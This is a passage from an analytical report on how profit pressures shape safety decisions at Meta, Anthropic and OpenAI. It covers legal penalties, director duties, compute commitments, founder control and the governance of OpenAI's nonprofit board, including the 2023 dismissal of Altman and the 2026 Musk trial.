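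Meta must also change its products. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., both of which only a parent can lift. An independent auditor will be able to take concerns directly to the attorneys general. The time limits become stricter if other platforms agree to similar terms, which suggests Meta feared losing teenagers to its competitors.

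The largest sum was at stake in a separate New Mexico case about privacy. In September a jury found that Meta had wilfully lied on 26 occasions, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. The false statements concerned hate speech and misinformation as well as data privacy. Some were made after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained millions of Facebook users' data without their consent. The state asked the judge for $35 billion to $40 billion. Meta argued that nobody had proved any harm and proposed between $345 million and $3.45 billion, according to Law360's *Judge Should Penalize Meta $40B In Latest Trial, NM Argues*.

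On 21 October the judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion. The company expects to win on appeal, according to The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026).

| Decision in 2026 | Who decided | Outcome for Meta | Amount | Meta's response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Los Angeles, March | Jury | Liable, with Google, for harming one user's mental health | $6 million between both companies | Appealed in July |
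| New Mexico child safety, March | Jury | Misled users about risks to children | $375 million | Said it would appeal |
| New Mexico child safety, August | Judge | Products harmed a significant number of people | $567 million and supervised changes | Had disputed the claims |
| States' settlement, August | Agreement that a judge approved | No finding of liability | About $12.7 billion fixed, $5.3 billion conditional | Denied the allegations |
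| New Mexico privacy, September and October | Jury on liability, judge on the penalty | Wilfully made false statements | $25 billion | Expects to win on appeal |

### Whether the penalties are large enough

The day before the settlement, the states' lawyers showed the Oakland jury a 2023 slide deck on Meta's strategy for responding to regulation. One slide read, "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." Francesco Fogu, a design director who had co-written the deck, said he did not remember writing it, according to the Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026). A single slide does not prove that Meta followed this policy, but it matches the reasoning about scam advertisements, in which staff compared a fine with the revenue from the conduct that would lead to it.

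Most of the penalties of 2026 are small enough that that reasoning still holds. Meta made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025, so the $942 million it owes in the New Mexico child safety case is less than six days' profit. WNYC's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* reports that Meta's shares fell by less than half a percent after the August ruling. The fixed part of the states' settlement is about $1.3 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The conditional payments would raise that to about 0.9%, which is why Fortune's *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement* (2026) compares the deal to a 1% tax. The limits on teenagers' use could eventually cost Meta more than the payments do.

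The $25 billion order is different because it equals about five months' profit. A company that earned $7 billion a year from a harmful practice would lose money on it if it had to pay such a penalty more than once every three and a half years. If appeal courts uphold penalties of that size, they would contradict the premise that nothing outside these companies offsets the pursuit of profit. The internal forecast of at most $1 billion in fines for scam advertisements would also look like a poor guide to other kinds of lawsuit.

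Legal penalties still have less effect on the people who make the decisions because they come so late. In 2020, staff linked notifications to the time users spent. The states sued in 2023, and Meta will be paying the settlement for ten years after 2026. A manager who kept the notifications in 2020 could have been promoted twice and sold all her shares before the first payment. Shareholders will bear the cost, including many who bought their shares after the harm happened.

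### What carries over to AI companies

On an app that depends on advertising, each extra minute of use is another chance to show an advertisement. A chatbot subscriber who pays $20 a month pays the same for 10 hours of conversation as for 100, while each extra hour adds to the company's computing costs. Subscriptions therefore give a company less reason to prolong conversations. The company still has a reason to encourage regular use, because someone who uses a chatbot every day is more likely to renew, and OpenAI has set targets for how many people use ChatGPT.

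The two business models also overlap. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. Google and Meta pay for much of their AI work with advertising revenue, and in July 2025 Zuckerberg assured investors that Meta's existing business could fund its AI spending. The AI race had already affected safety work at Meta by then. Reuters found that in 2023 the company was devoting so many resources to AI and virtual reality that it told safety staff to limit their use of its computers and merely "keep the lights on".

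AI companies face almost the same problem with suspicious customers as Meta does with advertisers. They sell access to their models to businesses, which commonly pay according to how much they use. Suppose a company thinks there is an 80% chance that a customer who spends $1 million a month is using its model to write fraudulent messages. The company has to decide how certain it must be before closing the account, knowing that closing it means losing the revenue and that strangers may lose their savings if it waits. Rules that treat large accounts more leniently than small ones, or that limit how much revenue a safety team's actions may cost the company, would be as worrying at an AI company as they were at Meta.

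Unlike most companies that train frontier models, Meta is also a mature business. Its staff can use years of data and constant trials to estimate what a change to notifications will cost. A young AI company cannot as easily estimate the cost of a six-month delay, because much of its value depends on customers it has yet to win. It may fear losing its place in the market, which is a stronger reason to hurry than losing 0.15% of revenue. On the other hand, a $25 billion penalty would be a greater threat to a company without $60 billion of annual profit.

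The legal risk may also be greater for AI companies. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act has long protected platforms from liability for what their users post. The states avoided it by suing Meta over the design of its products and its own statements. The law may protect a company even less if its chatbot encourages a teenager's self-harm, because the company's own model wrote the words. Chatbots have already come up in the New Mexico trial, where an expert on child exploitation described how adults and adolescents could use Meta's chatbots for sexualised conversations.

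AI companies have had less time to accumulate such a record, and courts have made fewer of their files public. Meta's research on grooming dates from 2019 and became evidence in a judgment seven years later. At that pace, internal documents about the AI releases of 2026 would reach a court around 2033.

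## How investors and boards press for profit

Meta's internal files show managers protecting revenue, but seldom show whether investors or directors had asked them to. The third premise of the critics' argument is that investors and boards favour profit or growth when either conflicts with safety. The law generally does not oblige directors to maximise profit, though this is a popular explanation for their behaviour. Investors have other ways of getting what they want, and at several of these companies the most influential person is a founder they cannot outvote.

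### What Delaware law asks of directors

Under Delaware law, directors are supposed to serve shareholders, but they have no deadline for making a profit. Courts are reluctant to second-guess informed, good-faith decisions, a principle called the business judgment rule. A shareholder who sues must overcome a presumption that the directors decided properly, and proof that the decision lost money is not enough.

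Suppose a board reads that an AI study assistant mishandles talk of self-harm in long conversations, and delays the launch by six weeks at a cost of $2 million. If the board's minutes mention the risk of lawsuits and lost trust, a judge applying the business judgment rule will not ask whether three weeks would have been enough. The rule would usually also protect the board if it read the same results and launched on time. Because the rule leaves the choice to the directors, the decision depends on what influences them.

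The rule has limits. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court ruled against the controlling shareholders of Craigslist, a classified ads website, who had tried to protect its public-spirited culture from eBay, a minority shareholder. The judge held that directors of a for-profit company cannot openly reject the aim of increasing its value for shareholders. A delay that protects the company's long-term value would still be allowed, and directors of a public benefit corporation have even more freedom.

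The law can also push a board towards safety. In 2015, three people died in a listeria outbreak that investigators traced to Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder's lawsuit against the directors proceed because the complaint alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Directors of an AI company who never asked for safety reports could face a similar claim. But any damages would go to the company, not to the people its product had hurt.

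### Votes, funding and pay

Investors can replace directors who disappoint them if their shares carry enough votes, as they do at Microsoft. Investors do not always use this power to demand quick profits. In 2021 the investment firm Engine No. 1, which owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, won three seats on its board by persuading large fund managers that the oil company was unprepared for a low-carbon economy. Investors have less of this power at OpenAI, where a nonprofit appoints the directors, and at Anthropic, where a trust elects most of them.

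A company that spends more than it earns also depends on whoever provides its next round of funding. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, cites reports that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, no higher than two months before and about 20% below the company's own expectations. The company was struggling to raise $20 billion, even after lowering both the amount and the valuation it wanted. Even if no investor mentions safety, executives know that a successful release would make the money easier to raise and a long delay would make it harder.

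Forlini reported that OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and had $130 billion left, enough to last almost three years at that rate. The company had enough money to hold back a model for several months, as it had done with GPT-6.1 Astra in September, but it would eventually need new investors.

Executives' pay brings their interests closer to those of investors, but some forms of it encourage more risk than investors would want. One example is the stock option, a right to buy shares later at a fixed price. An executive might hold options to buy at $100, today's share price, and have to choose between two plans. The cautious plan would certainly raise the price to $105, while the risky plan is equally likely to take it to $130 or $70. Shareholders do better on average with the cautious plan, because the average price under the risky one is $100. But each of the executive's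 options would be worth $5 under the cautious plan and an average of $15 under the risky one, because it would be worth $30 if the price rose and nothing if it fell.

Ordinary shares do not have this effect, because their holder loses money when the price falls. A board can also tie pay to safety directly. In May 2024, after foreign hackers broke into its systems, Microsoft announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress in security. Its customers had complained loudly about the break-ins, so investors and the public wanted much the same thing. Studies of other industries have tried to measure how much share-linked pay changes safety.

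### Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending commitments

AI companies have to reserve computing power, or compute, years before they know how much they will sell. Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic would lose customers to competitors if it reserved too little and could be unable to pay if it reserved too much, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Waiting is also expensive. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that capacity rented at short notice was a main reason Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to a loss in the third.

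Anthropic's October 2026 filing described contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars but gave no total, so journalists added up different sets of them. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported one large group of agreements. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) also counted capacity that starts later, and *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) combined cloud services with leased chips. Anthropic published its own total in November, using accounts that ended three months later than those in the filing.

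| Total | Source | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $417 billion | Hoffman and colleagues | Future compute and infrastructure leases |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | Forlini | The $417 billion, plus capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | At least $475 billion of cloud purchases, plus leased chips |
| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz | A rough estimate of all compute commitments |
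| $895.4 billion | Rijo | Anthropic's own total on 2 November, including leases |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | Anthropic's own total on 10 November |

The last figure is the most complete, but it covers payments that Anthropic would make over the years to 2045. About $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Some of the money may never fall due. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), $213.8 billion of the slightly earlier total depends on conditions, such as suppliers finding finance, or comes from contracts that allow termination. The total also leaves out a further $150 billion to $175 billion in agreements that have no fixed price.

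Anthropic's firmest commitments are to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion in total, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Anthropic's customers have made few such promises. Kahn reports that many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, and Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

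Fixed bills make it more expensive for a company to withhold a model. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion, which is slightly less than the $70.7 billion in fixed bills due over the following twelve months. If it withheld a model and its revenue was 20% lower for half a year, it would lose about $6.8 billion in revenue and still owe the roughly $35 billion due in that period. A company that rented compute by the day could cut its costs when its sales fell.

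Even so, these commitments do not force Anthropic to release any particular model. It had $131 billion in hand before its stock-market listing raised more, and Amodei has said it plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, a level it expects to exceed 90% of the time. It could also use idle capacity to test the model it was withholding. The bills would matter most during a long pause or if several things went wrong at once.

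Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, and they also sell it compute, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by strategic business partners, so these companies have much less influence through votes than through compute. Anthropic has warned that they could put their own needs first when capacity is scarce. Other companies also depend on Anthropic's growth. By June 2026 it had signed $321.4 billion of data centre leases that had not yet started, and the builders can borrow because Anthropic has promised to pay, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

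OpenAI does not publish its accounts. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counted $730.4 billion of signed OpenAI contracts in mid-November, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. It put Anthropic's total at $671.5 billion, well below Anthropic's own figure, so OpenAI's total might also be higher if OpenAI counted everything that Anthropic counts. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the total it could avoid paying.

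OpenAI plans to spend $856 billion on compute and infrastructure between 2026 and 2030, according to a July presentation described in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). In February it had given investors a target of about $600 billion, though that may have covered compute alone. The $856 billion includes much of what OpenAI has already contracted to buy, so adding it to the value of those contracts would count the same spending twice.

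### What owners can lose

Shareholders have limited liability. They can lose what they paid for their shares, but people the company harms cannot make them pay more. This protection lets people invest in businesses they do not run, but it also means that owners bear no further cost from a disaster once the company is worth nothing.

A hypothetical company worth $500 billion is deciding whether to release a model. The release has a 99% chance of adding 10%, or $50 billion, to the company's value and a 1% chance of destroying the company and doing $10 trillion of harm to everyone else.

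- Owners' expected gain: (99% × $50 billion) − (1% × $500 billion) = $44.5 billion
- The public's expected loss: 1% × $10 trillion = $100 billion

The owners profit on average from a release that costs the world $55.5 billion more than it earns them. With these payoffs, they would accept any chance of disaster below about 9%. If they had to pay for all the harm, that limit would fall to about 0.5%.

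Compulsory insurance could close part of this gap. If everyone knew the chance of disaster was 1%, a fair premium would be 1% of the promised payout, so $4.45 trillion of cover would cost $44.5 billion and cancel the owners' gain. But nobody sells insurance on anything like that scale, and in practice the company, its critics and its insurer would all estimate the chance of disaster differently.

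Many shareholders also own other companies, which a disaster would damage. An index fund that held the same percentage of every listed company would gain its share of the $44.5 billion, but lose on its other holdings if the disaster struck. It should oppose the release only if the disaster would do more than $4.45 trillion of harm to other listed companies, which a very large catastrophe might well do. But most of the harm from a product that injures teenagers or helps fraudsters falls on families, and does not appear in the value of any fund.

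Limited liability protects people only as shareholders, so courts can still hold an executive responsible for a fraud she committed herself. The owners in the example, however, need not have broken any law or wished anyone harm.

### When the founder outvotes the board

Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so the idea of a board pushing a reluctant chief executive towards profit describes the company poorly. On 20 October 2026, seven holding companies that he controls signed a document approving a change to Meta's charter, without a shareholder meeting. They had 56.1% of the votes, according to Meta's *Schedule 14C Information Statement* (2026). *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026) puts his share at 60.6%. The lower figure covers only the companies that signed, and he may control other shares as well.

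The change creates a class of nonvoting shares from January 2027. Hoffman (2026) points out in *Meta’s new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI* that Meta will be able to issue them to raise cash, buy companies or recruit AI researchers without weakening Zuckerberg's control. If Meta had instead issued ordinary voting shares equal to about 12% of the existing votes, his seven companies' share of the votes would have fallen to half.

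Meta's board had some influence over the new shares. A special committee of independent directors recommended them, and *Zuckerberg strikes deal with Meta's board to stay in California* (Barrett, 2026) describes the change as a bargain that depends on Zuckerberg staying for eight years. The directors could negotiate over a deal that benefited him personally, since Delaware courts look more closely at a controlling shareholder in such deals, but the directors have much less power over when he launches a product.

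Zuckerberg has used his control to spend heavily at the expense of current profit. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta's costs rose 68% from a year earlier and its operating profit fell 37%, from $20.5 billion to $13 billion, as it built what Zuckerberg calls "personal superintelligence for everyone", according to Meta (2026). That one-quarter fall of $7.5 billion is about 56 times the $135 million that Meta's team vetting suspicious advertisers was allowed to cost it in six months of 2025. Zuckerberg presumably expects AI, but not a crackdown on scams, to earn the money back. Still, since he will give up so much profit for something he wants, investors' demands for immediate profit cannot explain the revenue guardrail.

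Investors without enough votes to overrule a founder can still influence him through the share price. A low price reduces a founder's own wealth and makes it harder to keep employees who are paid in shares. Meta's share price fell by about 64% in 2022 as Zuckerberg spent billions on virtual reality. In October that year the investor Brad Gerstner published a letter urging him to cut staff and spending. Meta announced 11,000 layoffs two weeks later, and Zuckerberg called 2023 its "year of efficiency". Investors' demands for profit do not always push a company to develop technology faster, since Gerstner wanted Meta to spend less on ambitious technology.

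Elon Musk has similar control over xAI. Alphabet's founders hold about 53% of the votes, but neither is chief executive. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, answers to a board that the founders can replace. The single share that gives Anthropic's co-founders their 50.1% carries no right to money, although they also own valuable shares of other kinds.

The usual account of investors and directors pressing management for returns fits Microsoft much better than it fits companies controlled by their founders. At those companies, much depends on what the founder wants, which might be wealth, victory over a rival, a place in history or a safe technology. A conscientious founder could accept lower profits, but one who wants to win may hurry even when investors would prefer him to spend less.

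### Whether only profit-maximisers stay at the frontier

A broader argument is that motives hardly matter, because competition for money will drive out any AI company that does not maximise profit. Training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, which only large technology companies and investors can provide. If these backers thought a company might refuse to release a model for the public's sake, they would fund a rival instead. A cautious company must therefore act like a greedy one, or fall behind and lose its researchers, its compute and its influence over other companies.

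Some of what Anthropic has told investors fits this argument. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic used its October filing to play down the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so that it would sound like a normal business. In his reading, Anthropic also expected to lose to its rivals unless it used AI to build better AI.

But investors have given Anthropic $141 billion without getting control of it. In November, before they bought its shares on the stock market, the company warned them that it might "imminently" reach a threshold in its own safety framework that would trigger extra precautions. Investors will evidently accept some caution from a company whose revenue is growing quickly, though they have not yet had to accept caution that costs them a large part of their money.

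The argument also depends on a small disadvantage becoming fatal. Suppose two companies start at the same size. One doubles its revenue every year, and the other gives up some sales for safety and grows by 90% a year. After five years, the careful company is 77% as large as its rival. It could probably still train frontier models, unless customers all switch to whichever model is slightly better or investors fund only the leader. If caution cut its growth to 50% a year, it would be less than a quarter of its rival's size, and the argument would be much more convincing. How much caution slows growth therefore matters more than whether a company maximises profit in every decision.

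### When safety pays

Safety can also bring in money. Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. A bank that offers its customers a chatbot does not want it to invent an interest rate or reveal someone's balance. Rijo counts about 250 customers that each spend more than $10 million a year with Anthropic, enough to demand test results and have their own staff check them. Because many can leave quickly, a serious failure could reduce revenue within weeks, much sooner than a lawsuit would.

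Business customers care mainly about failures that hurt them. A bank that uses an AI model loses nothing if a stranger uses the same model to write convincing scam messages to pensioners, and it may prefer a cheaper model to one whose maker spends more on preventing such misuse.

Reputation gives companies a reason to prevent a wider range of harm, since a company that the public blames for a disaster may lose customers who were never in danger. But people may blame the whole industry. If an accident at one of five equally large companies led to rules that cost each of them $10 billion, the careless company would bear only a fifth of the total. Lawsuits can also make a company pay for harm to strangers, if the victims can trace the harm to the company and it can afford the damages. The argument that safety is profitable is therefore strongest for visible failures that hurt paying customers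 and weakest for catastrophes.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out which companies in a supply chain have most reason to invest. In this model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each agency over the price, each agency decides how much extra training to add, and finally they compete for customers. An agency's cost of serving each customer is

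cost = a + b ÷ nᵝ

where n is the amount of data used in safety training, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the size of the costs that accidents add, and β measures how quickly more data reduces them. If β is 0.5, four times as much data halves the cost of accidents.

Tsoy finds that competition generally makes the agencies invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's total profit. For example, extra safety training for its chatbot might cost an agency $1 million, save it $600,000 in accidents and win it $700,000 of profit from its only rival. The agency is then $300,000 better off doing the training, whatever its rival does. If both do it, neither wins profit from the other, and each ends up $400,000 worse off than if neither had, though their customers get a safer chatbot.

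The provider may invest too little, because it pays for all of its training but has to share the benefit. If $6 million of training is worth $10 million to the agencies, and bargaining gives the provider half of that, it would receive only $5 million, so it does not do the training. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are in the provider's position when they sell models to other businesses. This result partly supports the critics' view of frontier companies, even though the market works better among those companies' customers.

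The model covers everyday errors, such as offensive replies and bad legal advice, but not catastrophic risks. It assumes that accidents hurt the agencies through penalties or lost reputation, so it does not cover harm that nobody notices. Within those limits, Tsoy finds that a legal minimum level of safety increases investment, whether it applies to the provider or to its customers. A very strict minimum reduces their profits and might slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market.

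## OpenAI's nonprofit board and its power over investors

A founder with most of the votes can overrule investors for any reason. OpenAI and Anthropic have given some of that power to mission guardians, meaning directors or trustees who can put a company's stated mission above its investors' interests. If these guardians work, the critics' fourth premise, that nothing inside the company offsets the pursuit of profit, is wrong.

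Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, call guardians "fully insulated" if investors cannot remove them. OpenAI's guardians are fully insulated because the directors of its parent nonprofit choose their own successors. Anthropic's are only partly insulated, since a large enough majority of shareholders can dismiss them. Full insulation protects guardians from demands for profit, but also from being removed for poor judgement. Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals" because they act for humanity, which cannot vote them out.

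### Why a nonprofit controls OpenAI

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit, which meant it had no owners. Its aim was to develop AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". By 2017 the founders had decided they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers. Musk wanted to control it, the others refused, and he left the board in 2018, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

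In 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit moved its staff and business into a for-profit subsidiary so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion. Microsoft later committed up to $13 billion and held 49% of the subsidiary, but the nonprofit's directors still controlled it. OpenAI capped investors' profits at a multiple of what they put in and advised them to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation".

The nonprofit kept control of OpenAI largely because of charity law. State attorneys general supervise charities and can object if one gives up assets that should serve its charitable purpose. Those of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates, have authority over OpenAI. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed making the nonprofit a shareholder without control. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had made new funding conditional on a for-profit company with no cap on profits.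 OpenAI dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control in May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general.

### Five days in November 2023

The nonprofit's board had six members in November 2023. Altman was chief executive, Brockman chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist. The other three were Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive.

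On 17 November, four board members dismissed Altman in a video call. They said in a public statement that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Brockman resigned in protest, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft heard the news only minutes before the public did.

Microsoft publicly expressed confidence in Murati's team while privately pressing the board to bring Altman back. Thrive Capital and other investors also campaigned for his return. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One director replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". This was a defensible reading of a charter that put safety above profit, but it gave employees little reason to support the board.

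On 19 November the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. The next day, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

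The board gave in on 22 November. Altman returned as chief executive, every director except D'Angelo left, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about AI safety, had prompted Altman's dismissal.

### Testimony and verdict in Musk's lawsuit

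The former directors gave a fuller account in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft, which went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission and profiting from it.

Toner testified that Sutskever started the process by telling her he had serious concerns about Altman. She said she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who reported from the trial. She was not surprised, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things". Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the whole board had been extremely concerned that nobody told it about the release. Musk's lawyers also represented Zilis, but Toner's account agrees with hers.

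McCauley said that Altman resisted oversight and lied, and that senior staff had complained. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to Piedmont Exedra. She also testified that Altman had wrongly claimed that OpenAI's lawyers saw no need for an internal safety board to review GPT-4 Turbo before its launch in India, Sarkari Forms reported. If she is right, the later review separated trust from safety too sharply, because a board that cannot believe its chief executive about safety reviews has a safety problem even if the model itself is harmless.

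Asked under cross-examination whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman answered "I believe so", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In recorded testimony, Murati said Altman told people opposite things and was "creating chaos", Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported. But she had wanted him back because OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and the board had not followed a process that people could trust.

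David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify, criticised OpenAI's 2023 and 2025 deals with Microsoft. He said the nonprofit had given up a lot without properly assessing what it got in return. A lawyer for Microsoft pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion, and asked which part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer replied that the nonprofit could have had more.

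On 18 May, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the case. Musk had three years to sue, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026), and the jury concluded that he had known of the conduct for longer than that when he sued in 2024. His lawyer promised to appeal.

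The verdict therefore does not settle whether OpenAI betrayed its mission. The testimony is more useful because the witnesses spoke under oath and several of them agreed, though the directors who dismissed Altman had an interest in justifying their decision. Musk also had an interest, since he runs a competing AI company, and OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had supported creating a for-profit arm.

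### Whether money defeated the board

One reading of Sam Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023 is that investors and employees with shares overruled a board that had tried to do its job. Investors had been about to buy shares from employees, but began to withdraw after the dismissal. When a sale went ahead in February 2024, shares worth $1 million at the previous year's valuation could sell for about $2.8 million. Microsoft's job offer also made it safe for employees to sign the letter threatening to resign, since they expected to have another job if they left.

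On the other reading, the board failed because of its own mistakes. It gave employees no evidence against a popular chief executive and barely warned its largest investor. It also lost the support of Murati and Sutskever, who had both complained about Altman and should have been its strongest allies. Their complaints make it hard to believe that everyone who signed the letter did so only because they admired him or wanted to sell shares.

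Money and poor process could both have contributed to the board's defeat, because employees with a lot to lose needed a good reason to accept the loss, and the board didn't give them one. If money alone had decided the outcome, the board would have lost even if it had published its evidence on the first day, which is impossible to test now. If the cause was only poor process, employees with nothing to sell should have signed the letter as readily as those with millions at stake, but nobody has published the figures needed to check this.

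In either case, the directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not run the company without its staff or Microsoft's computing power. This supports the critics' view that formal control by guardians can fail when it threatens a great deal of money. It is weaker evidence about whether a board could delay one dangerous model, because a delay would cost employees less than the collapse of the company and might be easier to explain to them.

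### What changed in October 2025

The attorneys general allowed OpenAI to remove the cap on profits and turn its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. Its 26% stake in the company was worth about $130 billion at the time, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The foundation will receive the right to more shares if the company's value rises far enough.

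The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove any of them. Other shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months if holders of two-thirds of the shares outside the Foundation agree. If each share carries one vote, this requires about 49% of the company's shares. Microsoft, with 27%, would need support from the holders of nearly half the shares that employees and other investors own. The Foundation could then immediately appoint replacements who shared the dismissed directors' views. Investors could not remove anyone from the Foundation's own board.

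Directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions. On everything else, they have the usual balancing duty of a public benefit corporation. Not For Private Gain points out that the mission previously outranked profit in every decision. Which duty applies therefore depends on what counts as a safety or security question. OpenAI has not published its definition, and both subscription prices and launch dates could affect safety.

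Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, the Foundation must also approve any change to the company's mission and any sale of its major assets. It must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control. A San Francisco court would settle disputes about the agreement. The Foundation's board is therefore accountable to authorities outside the company, even though investors cannot dismiss its members.

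The two boards have mostly the same members. In early September 2026, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter also sat on the company's board, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). The two newest directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that OpenAI features as customers on its website. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each, but as Foundation directors they may still have to review decisions they made as company directors. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

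OpenAI agreed that, within a year of the restructuring, at least two Foundation directors would not serve on the company's board, including the chair of the Safety and Security Committee (Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025)). Kolter, who chairs the committee, was the only such director until the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano in September 2026. Christiano also joined the committee, and he attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer.

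Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He also advises the US government on testing AI models, but will recuse himself from any of that work that concerns OpenAI or involves evaluating a model. He has warned that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026). A board that only wanted to reassure investors would probably not have chosen him. However, he has only one vote on the committee and cannot vote on the company's board.

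### Who can stop a dangerous model

Suppose tests suggest that a new OpenAI model could help an amateur break into a hospital's computers. The Safety Advisory Group, a team of safety leaders from across the company, reviews whether the safeguards are strong enough. It can recommend releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening its safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Altman, or someone he designates, then accepts or rejects the recommendation. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees that decision and can demand more safeguards or halt the release.

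The nonprofit board has final authority, but it depends on the company for most of its information. This was the former directors' complaint about Altman in 2023. Kolter can attend all meetings of the company's board and receives the same information as its directors, but this helps only if management has told them about a problem.

Kolter testified at the Musk trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no resistance. His testimony is the best direct evidence that OpenAI's overseers restrain the company. It would be stronger if he had said which models the committee delayed, for how long and at what cost. A three-day delay before a minor release would show much less restraint than a three-month delay while a competitor was gaining customers.

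The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have their own staff, although the company must provide the Foundation with the resources it reasonably needs. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety researchers, so he may not have been denying the committee's role. If the committee has no researchers of its own, it must rely on the judgement of people whose employer wants to release the model.

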